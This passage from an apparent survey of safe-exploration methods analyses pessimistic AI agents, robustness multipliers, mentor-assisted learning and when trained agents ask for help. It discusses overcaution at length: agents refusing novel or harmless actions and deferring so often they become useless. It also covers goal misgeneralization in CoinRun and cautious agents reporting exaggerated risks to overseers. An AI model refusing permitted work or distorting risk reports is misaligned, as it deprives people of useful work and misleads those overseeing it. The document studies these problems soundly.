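Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent will not be the first to cause an event that a simple enough program can recognize, although a mentor might. They describe their safety bound as tighter than Cohen and Hutter's, which also weakens as the true environment becomes more complex. The mentors need only know a safe action, not recognize every dangerous one. They also take over at random moments so the agent can learn from anything they do better. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually matches or beats its best mentor at almost every step.

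The share of time the mentors are in control shrinks to zero, but slowly. Under the schedule used in the proof, the chance of starting a random mentor session at step t is t^(−1/3), and the sessions grow longer over time. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.99, which looks roughly 100 steps ahead, each session around the millionth step lasts about 230 steps and starts after about 100 steps of independent action, so the mentors would still be in control about 70 percent of the time.

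The guardrail is also cautious about novel actions, because familiar data cannot make the rival theory less plausible, but it has no mentor to try them. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem, because some simple theories will predict harm from harmless actions however much data the guardrail has. They suggest adding a mentor who demonstrates harmless behavior.

The next table compares the rules. "Next-best action" means that the rule includes no option to get outside help. This decision doesn't require any, because the familiar action is safe under both models.

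| Rule | Inputs | What it guards against | What makes it relax about the novel action | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Models and their weights | Failure, in proportion to its average probability | Nothing needed, since it accepts at once | Next-best action |
| Multiplier rule with fixed λ | One reference model, λ | Errors that enlarge risks the reference model admits | A lower λ, or a reference model with less risk of failure | Next-best action |
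| Multiplier rule with λ that follows fit | Structured models, their weights and their record | Errors around each model, when the models have predicted badly | Accurate predictions about any action, including the familiar one | Next-best action |
| Pessimistic agent | World models, their weights, β, a mentor | The worst model in the robustness set | A successful trial by the mentor | The mentor |
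| Golden Handcuffs agent | World models, their weights, L, one or more mentors | Large imagined losses after novel acts | A successful trial by a mentor | A mentor |
| Cautious guardrail | World models, their weights, α, a definition of harm and a risk limit | The highest probability of harm under any plausible model | Evidence from the novel action that makes the rival implausible | Next action it permits, or a halt if there is none |

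## How much error should the agent fear?

In the comparison above, the multiplier agent refused the novel action once λ passed 7.6, and Cohen and Hutter's agent refused it once β reached 0.97. A designer can't tell from those thresholds which setting to choose. If λ is too low, the coin agent keeps making its losing bet on tails, and if λ is too high, the agent passes up good bets even when its model is right. Economists have tried to derive λ from the agent's data, and a designer can use Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem to derive β from the risk they will tolerate.

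### Fearing only what the data could hide

Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, propose that an agent fear only those models that its data could not reliably distinguish from its reference model. To measure how hard two models are to distinguish, they imagine a statistician who knows that the data came from either the reference model or one alternative, considers the two equally likely, and picks whichever gave the data the higher probability. The detection-error probability is the chance of picking the wrong model, averaged over the two cases. It is 50 percent when the models make identical predictions about the data, and it falls toward zero as informative data accumulate.

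Suppose the chance of heads is 0.4 under the reference model and 0.6 under the alternative. The statistician picks the alternative if more than half the tosses are heads. In 25 tosses, a coin with a 0.4 chance of heads gives 13 or more heads about 15 percent of the time. The opposite mistake is equally likely, so the error rate is also about 15 percent. After 100 tosses, it is about 2 percent.

Exact error rates are hard to compute for most economic models, although Okubo, in *On the Computation of Detection Error Probabilities under Normality Assumptions*, gives a simple method for one common class. Anderson and colleagues use an upper bound that the statistician Herman Chernoff suggested in 1952. For n independent observations, one version of it is

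error rate ≤ ½ · ( Σ √(p(y) q(y)) )ⁿ.

For the two coins, the sum is about 0.98, so the bound on the error rate is 30 percent after 25 tosses and 6.5 percent after 100. These figures are two or three times the actual rate, but they show how quickly it falls. The bound's exponent grows by about 0.020 nats per toss, a quarter of the relative entropy between the two coins. Anderson and colleagues derive the same ratio for models in which the state changes continuously under normally distributed shocks. The penalty in the multiplier rule is therefore closely related to how hard an error is to detect.

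To set λ, the designer tries a value, finds the worst-case model it produces, and computes the error rate for telling that model apart from the reference model. The designer raises λ if the error rate is above a chosen minimum and lowers λ if the rate is below it. The next table shows this procedure for the bet on tails, with a minimum of 10 percent.

| Tosses on record | Worst-case chance of heads | λ | Choice |
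|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.65 | 0.51 | Stay out |
| 100 | 0.53 | 0.26 | Bet tails |
| 10,000 | 0.41 | 0.03 | Bet tails |

Anderson and colleagues do not set a minimum error rate, but their examples suggest a range from about 8 to 18 percent. With 200 quarters of economic data, they call alternatives difficult to detect when the error rate is somewhat above 8 percent and easy to detect when it is 0.2 percent. In an example about household saving, the alternatives they call difficult to detect have error rates of roughly 18 percent or more. The coin agent's choice after 25 tosses depends on which end of this range the designer picks. The 0.6 coin has an error rate of 15 percent, so an agent with a minimum of 8 percent guards against it and does not bet, while an agent with a minimum of 18 percent does not guard against it and bets on tails.

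The method came out of research on why stocks have earned so much more than safe bonds. QuantEcon's online lecture *Doubts or Variability?* describes an influential model that could match the returns only with a risk-aversion coefficient of around 50 or 75, which many economists found implausible. Investors who distrust their models will also demand higher returns, and detection errors indicate how much distrust is reasonable. Anderson and colleagues find that model errors too small to detect easily could explain a substantial part of the extra return on stocks, but not all of it. Hansen and Sargent's *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics* (2010) also presents detection errors as a way to keep robustness within empirically plausible limits.

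This research also suggests a way to separate distrust of a model from dislike of risk, which look the same in the coin agent's bets. If λ represents dislike of risk, it should presumably stay the same when the agent moves to a new environment, but if it represents distrust, the designer should reset it, because the same λ can produce a worst-case model that is hard to detect in one environment and easy to detect in another. Anderson and colleagues compare two economies. In the one where changes in consumption growth persist for years, a given λ produces a worst-case model that could be detected sooner from data, so λ should be lower there.

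### Detectable errors and costly errors

How hard an error is to detect has little to do with how much harm it would do. Suppose every payoff in the coin example becomes a thousand times larger. The worst-case model depends only on the product of λ and utility, so the designer can restore the original error rate by dividing λ by a thousand. The agent then chooses as it did before, although a wrong bet now loses a thousand times as much.

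The same problem arises with rare disasters. Suppose that under the reference model, a machine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each time someone uses it, and under an alternative, the chance is 1 in 100. The error rate for telling the two apart is about 23 percent after 100 uses and about 6.5 percent after 500. With a minimum error rate of 10 percent, the agent guards against the alternative after 100 uses but not after 500, whether a failure would scratch the floor or kill someone.

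Anderson and colleagues recognize that their test is simple. It treats both mistakes as equally bad, and they suggest that later work could study other consequences of robustness, such as lost utility. Lanzani cites a proposal by the economists Compte and Postlewaite to choose the λ that gives the best average results in reality. Suppose an agent's reference model gives heads a 0.4 chance, and the agent will face many coins, some with a 0.4 chance of heads and others with a 0.6 chance. A bet on tails gains 0.2 on average with the 0.4 coins and loses 0.2 with the 0.6 coins, so λ should be above 0.405 if most of the coins favor heads. This proposal takes the stakes into account, but the designer has to know how often the model is wrong.

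Another weakness is that the detection rule depends only on the number of observations, not on what they show. After 100 tosses, Lanzani's coin agent has seen about 60 heads, which is strong evidence against its 0.4 model. Yet under the detection rule with a minimum of 10 percent, its λ has fallen to 0.26. The agent avoids the losing bet for roughly the first 40 tosses and makes it from then on. The rule works as intended only if the reference model already fits the data. Anderson and colleagues do not specify how the agent chose that model. They also assume that ruling out the alternatives would take so long that the agent, which discounts the future, accepts misspecification as permanent.

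### Fear in proportion to misfit

Lanzani's agent sets λ by checking how well its structured models have predicted. After t observations, it uses

λ = LLR / (c · t),

where LLR is the log-likelihood ratio and c is a positive constant that the designer chooses. To find the LLR, the agent divides the highest probability that any distribution could have given to its data by the highest probability that any of its own models gave, then takes the logarithm. In the coin example, the best possible distribution simply uses the observed share of heads. The average LLR per toss is therefore the relative entropy from that observed share to the best structured model.

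If the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the average log-likelihood ratio is about 0.081 nats, so λ settles near 0.081/c. The agent stops preferring the bet on tails when λ reaches 0.405, so in the long run it declines the bet if c is below 0.2.

If the 0.4 model is right, the LLR doesn't grow with the number of tosses. It averages about half a nat, because the share of heads in any finite run differs a little from 40 percent. With c at 0.1, λ is about 0.5 after 10 tosses and 0.05 after 100. The agent typically doesn't bet for the first dozen tosses or so, then bets on tails and earns 0.2 a toss. With a fixed λ, it would bet on both coins or on neither.

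Lanzani turns these two cases into general requirements. One is the ε-safety described earlier, which limits how far the agent's long-run average can fall below the payoff it could have guaranteed. The other, ε-consistency, protects the agent from excessive caution when its models are nearly right. It requires some margin δ > 0 such that if at least one structured model is within δ of the truth in relative entropy for every action, then

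long-run average payoff ≥ expected payoff of the truly best action − ε.

His Proposition 1 shows that for any ε and any decision problem that meets certain conditions, some value of c makes the rule both ε-safe and ε-consistent. It also shows that in some problems, an agent cannot meet both requirements if its λ becomes negligible compared with the average LLR or grows without limit relative to it.

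If an agent divides the LLR by t^1.5, its λ falls toward zero even when the misfit persists. On the 0.6 coin it ends up betting on tails like an ordinary Bayesian, so it is not safe. If an agent divides the LLR by √t, its λ on the same coin is about 0.081√t, which keeps rising, so the agent is safe. But this agent can't tolerate even tiny errors. If the true chance of heads is 0.41, the 0.4 model is almost perfect and a bet on tails earns 0.18 a toss. The misfit is only 0.0002 nats, but λ is the misfit multiplied by √t, so it passes 0.405 after about 3.8 million tosses and the agent gives up the bet for good. A smaller error would only delay this, so no δ is small enough to make the agent consistent. Under Lanzani's own rule, λ would settle at 0.0002/c, and with c at 0.1 the agent would keep betting.

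### Where lenient and demanding agents end up

Lanzani calls an agent lenient if it attributes too much of its models' failure to chance, and demanding if it treats early failures as seriously as a statistician would treat long-run ones. The demanding type includes people who expect small samples to match the true probabilities closely, a mistake psychologists call belief in the law of small numbers. An agent that follows Lanzani's rule is "statistically sophisticated". The next table shows what happens when none of an agent's models correctly predicts the results of the action it settles on.

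| Type of agent | λ in the long run | How it evaluates actions | On the 0.6 coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | Falls to zero | As a Bayesian who trusts the best-fitting models | Bets on tails |
| Statistically sophisticated | Approaches the remaining misfit divided by c | With the multiplier rule around the best-fitting models | Stays out if c is below 0.2 |
| Demanding | Grows without limit | By the worst outcome that its models treat as possible | Stays out |

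If a model predicts those results correctly, the agent's fear disappears under any rule in which λ falls to zero along with the average LLR. The agent then chooses as a Bayesian whose beliefs match everything it sees, though it may still be wrong about actions it no longer takes.

Luck can also affect how fearful an agent becomes. Two agents with the same models and the same c may have different early experiences and settle on different actions. If the models explain one agent's action well but not the other's, the second agent will remain more cautious.

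Lanzani knows of no experiment that directly tests whether people behave this way. He finds indirect support in an experiment by Esponda and colleagues, in which some participants had a wrong model because they neglected base rates. After 200 rounds, their average choices lay between an even split and the choices that were best under that model. Participants without that model came much closer to the choices that were actually best. This suggests that people may rely less on a failing model without abandoning it, but the choices could have other explanations.

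### Cycles between bold and cautious action

An agent that follows Lanzani's rule may never settle on one action, like the central bank that alternates between aggressive and conservative policies. Lanzani shows that if the share of time the agent spends on each action stabilizes, it must satisfy a balance condition.

Suppose an agent's model predicts the results of a cautious action perfectly but misses the results of a bold action by 0.1 nats each time. The agent prefers the bold action when λ is below 0.4 and the cautious action when λ is above 0.4. If it takes the bold action a fraction α of the time, the average misfit is 0.1α and

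λ = 0.1α / c.

With c at 0.1, λ reaches 0.4 when α is 0.4. The agent's average misfit falls if it acts boldly less often than that, making it bolder, and rises if it acts boldly more often, making it more cautious. In the long run it therefore takes the bold action 40 percent of the time. Halving c to 0.05 lowers that share to 20 percent, and with c above 0.25 the agent takes the bold action permanently.

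Lanzani proves that a balance of this kind always exists, although it may put all the weight on a single action. In his central bank model, the bank spends more time on the aggressive policy when inflation reduces unemployment more effectively, in both the most and the least conservative balances. Lanzani argues that the bank might not notice the cycle and break out of it, because chance makes the switches hard to predict and the bank becomes nearly indifferent between the two policies, so it would gain little by stopping. That argument depends on the bank's own estimates of what each policy is worth. If the bold action carried a small chance of irreversible harm that the model left out, cycling would delay the harm but would not prevent it.

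### No universal constant

Proposition 1 does not provide a single c that suits every decision problem, partly because the right λ depends on the utility scale. If a designer multiplies every payoff by ten, c must also rise tenfold to keep the agent's choices the same. With c unchanged, Lanzani's rule makes the agent more cautious as the stakes rise, which the detection rule does not do. But how cautious the agent becomes depends on the designer's choice of c. Lanzani accepts this and cites the statistical principle that people should judge a model's errors in the context of the decisions they affect.

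Even within one problem, a value of c may be right for one possible truth and wrong for another. The next table shows how four coins would affect the earlier agent with models of 0.9 and 0.4.

| True chance of heads | Model the agent settles on | Bet that model favors | Actual average gain | Agent stays out if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.4 | Tails | +0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.55 | 0.4 | Tails | −0.1 | 0.11 |
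| 0.6 | 0.4 | Tails | −0.2 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | Heads | +0.4 | 0.07 |

With c at 0.1, the agent makes the right decision on all four coins. It would still bet on tails if the chance of heads were 0.51, but that bet loses only 0.02 a toss. The most it could lose on any coin is about 0.08 a toss, so the rule is ε-safe here only if ε is at least that large. To avoid every losing bet, the designer would have to lower c to about 0.05. The agent would then refuse to bet on the 0.7 coin and miss an average gain of 0.4. Consistency does not rule out that refusal, because neither model is close to 0.7.

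The designer can calculate the right c for this example only because the possible coins and payoffs are known. For a complicated problem, Proposition 1 guarantees that a suitable c exists but does not give its value.

The other important limit is that Proposition 1 requires a single model to fit best whichever action the agent takes. This excludes bandit problems, such as the choice between the familiar and the novel action. In that choice, Lanzani's rule reduced λ to zero while the novel action was untried. The coin meets the requirement because a bet doesn't affect the toss. An agent whose actions only change how noisy the data are can meet it too.

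The detection rule has the opposite result in that case. The designer cannot use the familiar payoffs to tell the main model from one in which the novel action nearly always fails, so the error rate stays at 50 percent however long the record is. The designer therefore has no reason to keep λ below any particular level, and with a high enough λ, the agent refuses the novel action. After a million familiar payoffs, the other rule gives no protection against a bad novel action and the detection rule allows unlimited fear of it, although the payoffs provide no evidence about what the action does.

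### Setting β from a tolerated risk

For Cohen and Hutter's agent, the designer can start from the probability of catastrophe they are willing to accept. The precedent theorem limits the risk that the agent causes an unprecedented event E to (1 − β)/(c_E · w(μ)). To keep the risk at or below a tolerated level δ, the designer therefore needs

1 − β ≤ δ · c_E · w(μ).

As before, w(μ) is the prior weight of the true world model, and c_E · w(μ) is the prior weight of the model that predicts no reward after E. (The constant c_E is unrelated to Lanzani's c.) Suppose w(μ) is 0.01 and c_E is 0.001. For a risk of 1 percent, 1 − β can be at most 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.01, or one in ten million.

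| β | Highest risk the theorem allows |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | No limit |
| 0.99999 | No limit |
| 0.999999 | 10 percent |
| 0.9999999 | 1 percent |

A designer might set β to 0.99, believing that this leaves a 1 percent risk. The formula then gives an upper limit of 1,000, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The agent might still be safe at that setting, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

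Unlike detection errors, this method lets the designer demand more protection against worse outcomes. But the agent has only one β, so the designer has to set it for the event that is hardest to guard against. The risks of separate events also add up. If there were a thousand possible catastrophes, each with a c_E of 0.001, keeping the total risk to 1 percent would require 1 − β to be one in ten billion.

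The designer knows neither w(μ) nor c_E. Finding w(μ) would require knowing which world model is true, and finding c_E would require describing the catastrophe, yet the theorem is attractive mainly because it covers catastrophes nobody can describe. Lower bounds on both numbers would be enough, but realistic bounds could be extremely small. Suppose a model's prior weight halves with each extra bit in the program that computes it. If c_E is 0.001, the program has only about ten extra bits to recognize the catastrophe and cut off the reward, enough to pick out one of 1,024 possibilities. If this took 100 extra bits, c_E would be about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and 1 − β would have to be about 8 × 10⁻³⁵.

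Cohen and Hutter suggest an initial period of mentor control, which would help with w(μ). If it raised the true model's weight from 0.01 to 0.9, the required 1 − β in the original example would increase from one in ten million to about one in 110,000. But c_E, the other unknown, would stay the same as long as the mentor avoided the catastrophe.

A β this close to one also affects the agent's ordinary decisions. Cohen and Hutter's informal reasoning about regularities implies that, at the setting in the original example, the designer could count on the agent to use a pattern only if the agent were more than 99.99999 percent sure the pattern was real.

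## When caution becomes timidity

Cohen and Hutter's agent may do very little when β is as high as the safety theorem can require. For almost any untried action, some world model fits everything the agent has seen and predicts that the action will end badly. Raising β adds more of these models to the robustness set, and one is enough to rule out an action.

Suppose the agent has a familiar action worth 0.6 and four novel actions, A to D, each worth 0.9 under its main model. The agent assigns 90 percent probability to the main model and 5, 2.5, 1.5 and 1 percent to four rival models. Under each rival model, one of the novel actions would end all reward.

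| β | Novel actions ruled out | What the agent does when it acts for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | None | Takes any novel action |
| 0.93 | A | Takes B, C or D |
| 0.96 | A and B | Takes C or D |
| 0.98 | A, B and C | Takes D |
| 0.995 | All four | Takes the familiar action |

If the set also included a model in which the familiar action was about to fail, only the mentor would be left.

One hypothesis could replace all four rivals, namely that reward ends the first time the agent does something its mentor has never done. If the agent considers this hypothesis, it rejects every new action, however promising. It could refute the hypothesis only by trying a new action itself, which it avoids. When the mentor tries a new action and it goes well, the agent can then take that action, but no other new ones.

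In a summary of Cohen and Hutter's paper, Cohen concedes that he doesn't know how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that people could trust. It might never become much better than a human, and a more pessimistic agent would have to observe more before it started acting. Rohin Shah, who reviewed the paper for the Alignment Newsletter, put this more strongly, writing that if β, the level of pessimism, is high enough for people to be confident the agent is safe, the agent may end up always deferring, which would make it useless. The probability of deferring eventually falls to zero, but perhaps not within any useful time.

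Shah still thinks people underrate the idea that AI systems could avoid existential catastrophe by not doing extreme things in new situations. But he doubts that a method with no information about human values can be both safe enough to rule out every catastrophe and useful enough to replace other AI techniques.

Some pessimism improves decisions. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) studies agents that learn from a fixed record of past behavior and cannot experiment. Pessimism makes such an agent overestimate actions less and underestimate them more. This often helps, because an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate can be misled by a single large overestimate, while an underestimate matters only if it makes the agent pass over a good action. An extremely pessimistic agent, however, underestimates every action its data don't cover well,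 including any good action that nobody has tried.

In 1994, Heger proposed an extremely cautious agent that judges each action by the worst return that could follow. Such an agent treats a one-in-a-million chance of a crash like a certain crash, so if every route carries some risk of one, it has no reason to prefer the safest. Gaskett found in 2003 that pessimism this extreme did more harm than good in practice, according to Cohen and Hutter, who draw on a survey by García and Fernández (2015).

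Gaskett proposed a milder rule, in which the agent assumes it has a fixed chance, at each later step, of taking the worst available action instead of the best. Suppose that chance is 10 percent. If the best next action from a place is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0, the place has a value of 0.9 and the agent will go there. If the worst action is worth −100, the value falls to −9.1 and the agent stays away.

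### When stopping is dangerous

Timidity can be dangerous as well as wasteful, because doing nothing is not always safe. Suppose a self-driving car detects an object ahead that it doesn't recognize. In an empty parking lot, it can stop and wait, but if it is halfway across a railway line, stopping may be the most dangerous thing it can do.

Suppose driving on carries a 12 percent chance of serious harm and waiting on the tracks carries a 40 percent chance. A guardrail that rejects any action with a risk above 10 percent would reject driving on. If the system stops by default after a rejection, the guardrail raises the risk from 12 to 40 percent. Checking the stop as well wouldn't help, because the guardrail would reject both options. The 2026 guardrail from Bengio and colleagues compares each action with doing nothing, so it would let the car drive on if it estimated the danger of waiting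 correctly.

Hedging against novelty doesn't reliably favor stopping either, since the car may never have stopped on a railway line before. In an emergency, an agent that avoids unprecedented actions may have no familiar option.

A fallback must therefore be safe in the state where the agent uses it, and the designer needs evidence that it is. Cohen and Hutter consider restricting weak agents in simple settings to actions that the mentor has already taken from the current state. But in a complex world, the agent almost never sees exactly the same state twice. And if the world changes over time, an action that was safe for the mentor last year may not be safe now.

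The agent also has to check its fallback in advance, because it may have no safe options left once it is in trouble. The car should make sure it can clear the railway line before driving onto it, and a surgical robot should ask for help before making a cut it may not be able to close.

Asking a person takes time too. At 100 kilometers an hour, a car travels about 280 meters in the ten seconds that a distracted driver might need to take over. The car needs a safe way to behave until then.

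### What asking for help can guarantee

Despite these limits, a mentor can tell the agent which untried actions are harmless, which the agent cannot safely learn alone. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study how often an agent must ask. In each round, their agent observes a situation and either acts or has the mentor choose. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these probabilities over all rounds, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether.

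The agent's chance of getting through every round safely is the product of its chances in each round, which makes the problem much harder than ordinary learning. With a 99.9 percent chance per round, it has only a 37 percent chance of getting through a thousand rounds. In most learning theory, only the average loss per round has to shrink toward zero, but here the total risk has to shrink. The agent also never sees the probabilities and learns only from what the mentor does when asked.

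To learn anything from the mentor's answers, the agent must be able to apply them to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. If x is the present situation, x′ is an earlier one, m(x, a) is the chance that action a avoids catastrophe in x, and π is the mentor's policy, then

|m(x, π(x)) − m(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

Copying what the mentor did in x′ changes the risk by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. For instance, a 3-millimeter and a 3.1-millimeter spot on an X-ray should usually call for similar treatment.

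This assumption is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that even with a perfectly safe mentor, an agent that asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds will, in the worst case, become nearly certain to cause a catastrophe as the number of rounds grows. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing which action is safe in one section gives no information about the next.

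Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds and 1,000 questions, with L equal to 1. The agent must guess in at least 90 percent of the sections, and it guesses wrong about half the time. Each wrong action has an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000, but the agent takes about 450,000 of them. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to avoid it.

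The agent can do much better if the mentor's behavior follows a learnable pattern. For example, the mentor might brake whenever an obstacle is closer than some fixed distance. Once the agent has seen the mentor brake at 20 meters, it can infer that the mentor would also brake at 10. Plaut and colleagues require the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough for a standard algorithm to learn. For some classes, they also require that the few situations that are hardest to learn not come up too often.

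Their algorithm keeps a weighted list of policies that the mentor might be following. It asks for help at random moments to find out which of these policies are wrong. It also asks before taking an action if the current situation is too far from every recorded situation in which the mentor took that action. The random questions limit the number of mistakes, and the distance rule limits the harm from each. As the number of rounds grows, the total added risk and the share of rounds in which the agent asks both approach zero.

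Cohen and Hutter needed the true world to be among the agent's models. Plaut and colleagues drop that requirement, but they still assume realizability for the mentor, whose true policy must be on the agent's list or closely approximated there. Their guarantee compares the agent's risk with the mentor's, so it is only as good as the mentor. They suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe in some application, it may be better not to use AI there.

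### Heaven, Hell and the cost of a long list of features

An agent with no other task could easily avoid catastrophe, so Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, ask whether an agent can also earn high reward when its actions have permanent effects. In their "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. An agent that avoids both may miss the high reward, but trying either one risks permanent low reward.

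Some definitions of success don't count this failure. Once the agent is in Hell, all its actions are equally bad, so it does as well as possible from then on. Plaut and colleagues put Cohen and Hutter's reward guarantee in this group because it compares the agent with its mentor from wherever the agent has ended up. Plaut and colleagues instead start the agent and the mentor in the same place, and each then faces the consequences of its own choices. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent loses almost all the reward it could have had.

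They prove that the earlier algorithm meets this standard without modification. Its questions and actions don't depend on the definition of catastrophe, so its guarantee covers every definition that satisfies local generalization. For example, a catastrophe could be defined as entering any group of states that the mentor would have avoided. The agent therefore tends to end up in the same kinds of states as the mentor, where it mostly takes the same actions. Its average shortfall in reward and the rate at which it asks for help both approach zero.

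Suppose an agent runs for T rounds and each situation takes n features to describe. Under the improved bounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about T^(1/(2n+2)) mistakes, and each adds a risk of at most about T^(−1/(n+1)). With one feature and a million rounds, that is about 32 mistakes with a risk of 0.001 each, or 3 percent in total. With 100 million rounds, the agent makes about 100 mistakes, but the risk of each falls to 0.0001, so the total is 1 percent. An agent that expects to run longer has to apply a stricter test of familiarity from the start.

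The bound on the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help is roughly T^(−1/(2n+2)). The next table shows what this would mean for the mentor, again without the constants.

| Features | Share of rounds with a question, over a million rounds | Over a billion rounds | Rounds needed to bring the share down to 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 percent | 0.6 percent | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10 percent | 3 percent | 10¹² |
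| 10 | 53 percent | 39 percent | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 93 percent | 90 percent | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

These are upper limits, and an agent in a well-behaved environment might ask for help much less often. But a camera image has far more than 100 features, so the theorem gives little reason to expect that a human could stop supervising a camera-based agent within any practical period. This is because the mentor's answers have to cover the whole space of situations, and the number of small regions in that space grows exponentially with n.

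Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs to measure the distance between situations perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has. They suggest giving the agent a set of recorded examples at the start, so it doesn't have to learn everything by asking the mentor. They would also like agents to learn from bad experiences that fall short of catastrophe, as people do after food poisoning.

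### Do trained agents ask at the right moment?

In earlier robotics work, asking for help late was often good enough. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained agents to recognize and avoid states they couldn't get out of on their own, such as having pushed an object off a table. The agents called for help if they entered one, so a person didn't have to watch the training as closely. This approach works when the person can undo the mistake, for example by putting the object back.

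If a mistake would cause permanent damage, the agent has to ask for help before making it. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether trained agents do this in CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps toward a coin. The coin was always at the far right during training but could be anywhere in the test. Agents trained this way learn to run to the right and ignore the coin. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one only during training.

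The researchers let the agent ask for help from a second agent, which they had trained on levels with the coin in random places. They first tried five rules based on how uncertain the agent was about its next action. Under one rule, it asked for help when the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold taken from training. They ran each experiment on 1,000 generated levels and compared the rules at the same rate of asking.

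All five rules did better than no help, even when the agent rarely asked. But the agent mostly asked after it had passed the coin and reached the right-hand wall. It rarely asked when it came across the coin in the middle of the level, although the coin's position was the one important difference from training. Trinh and colleagues then tried a separate program that detects unusual inputs, which worked better, particularly when it examined the agent's internal representation of the scene instead of the raw image.

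In this experiment, asking the expert for help at random moments beat all five uncertainty rules and roughly matched the anomaly detector. The random requests were spread across the level, so some came early enough for the expert to guide the agent to the coin.

To find out how much better an agent could do, the researchers used the test levels to train two policies for when to ask for help, which a real designer couldn't do. The policy that used the raw image asked 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy that used the agent's internal representation asked 6.1 percent of the time when the coin was present and 13.4 percent when it was absent, mostly near ledges. Both did better than the expert playing alone.

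This suggests that the agent's internal representation did not include the coin. The coin had never mattered separately from the right-hand wall during training, so the agent had no reason to learn about it. An agent like this can't register uncertainty about the coin, whatever threshold the designer chooses. The experiment covers one game and one training method, but it shows that an agent's uncertainty can fail to signal a change when its model leaves out the thing that changed.

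A broader test gave similarly mixed results. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduced YRC-Bench, a set of tasks in which a novice decides at every step whether to act or let an expert take control. The novice can also take control back, which most earlier systems of this kind did not allow. It has mastered its training tasks alone, then faces unfamiliar tasks alongside an expert it has never worked with.

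For each step under expert control, the benchmark deducts α times the average reward per step that the expert earns on the test tasks, where α runs from 0 to 1 (this α is unrelated to the guardrail's). If the expert usually earns 10 points over 100 steps, the average is 0.1 a step. With α at 0.5, the deduction for 40 expert steps is 2 points. With α at 1, a novice that always defers ends up with approximately zero, however good the expert is. Danesh and colleagues score each method across a range of α values, because asking for help often may be sensible when the deduction is small but wasteful when it is large.

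Danesh and colleagues trained and evaluated more than 2,600 policies, using 23 methods in 19 environments that included grid puzzles, video games and simulated robot tasks. No method was consistently best, and all of them performed substantially worse than a policy trained with access to the test tasks and the expert. They attribute this gap mainly to the simple kinds of policy these methods are limited to.

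They also had to choose among policies without seeing the test, so they simulated it on the training tasks, with the novice acting as the expert and a deliberately undertrained copy of it acting as the novice. They chose policies well this way, but the designer needs to know roughly how badly the novice will do on the real test in order to weaken the copy by the right amount. That is hard to estimate for a danger nobody has anticipated.

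The experts in both experiments were programs that answered instantly and never tired. People have limited attention, and dangerous moments are usually rare, so false alarms can take up most of a supervisor's time. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 steps a day, of which 10 are dangerous. It asks for help on 90 percent of the dangerous steps and on 5 percent of the harmless ones. Its supervisor then receives about 509 requests a day, of which 9 concern dangerous steps. At two minutes each, answering them would take 17 hours. A supervisor who has approved 50 harmless requests in a row may also not look closely at the next one. For half the requests to concern dangerous steps, the agent would have to ask on fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless steps.

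Without a supervisor, the same false alarms become refusals. The agent would refuse about 500 harmless steps a day to avoid 9 of the 10 dangerous ones.

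## Does hedging distort what the agent believes?

A supervisor with hundreds of requests to review can't give them all the same attention. To decide which to examine first, they need to know how likely each danger is. A cautious agent may be able to tell them, depending on which part of it the designer made cautious.

In one design, the agent's probabilities are its best estimates, and pessimism affects only its choice of action. Lanzani's agent and Cohen and Hutter's agent both work this way, since they weight their models by Bayes' rule just as an agent without pessimism would. In the other design, the probabilities themselves are pessimistic, and the agent maximizes expected utility in the usual way.

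### The same refusal with different reports

The multiplier agent that refused the novel action acted as if a 1 percent risk of failure were about 95 percent. An agent that believed the risk was 95 percent would also refuse, but if an overseer asked about the risk, it could only report 95 percent. The multiplier agent could report its estimate of 1 percent and explain that it doesn't trust the estimate enough to proceed.

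An overseer who knew the formula could try to undo the exaggeration. When failure causes a loss of 1 unit and λ is 7.6, the hedge multiplies the odds of failure by e^7.6, or about 2,000, so dividing by 2,000 recovers the original odds. But the factor depends on the size of the loss. If a second hazard has a 10 percent chance of happening and would cause a loss of half a unit, the factor is only about 45 and the pessimistic probability is 83 percent. The exaggerated probabilities therefore make the 1 percent hazard look more likely than the 10 percent one. They also already reflect how bad each outcome is, so an overseer who then weighs the harm separately counts it twice.

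Exaggeration can also remove the information an overseer needs. Suppose a maintenance agent can't believe that any machine's risk of failing this month is below 90 percent. Of 100 machines, two have an 80 percent risk and the rest have a 1 percent risk, but the agent reports 90 percent for all of them. The overseer learns from experience that only about 2.6 percent of these warnings come true. If an inspection is worthwhile only when the risk is above 5 percent, the overseer will stop inspecting. With accurate reports, the overseer would have inspected the two high-risk machines, which account for about 62 percent of the expected failures.

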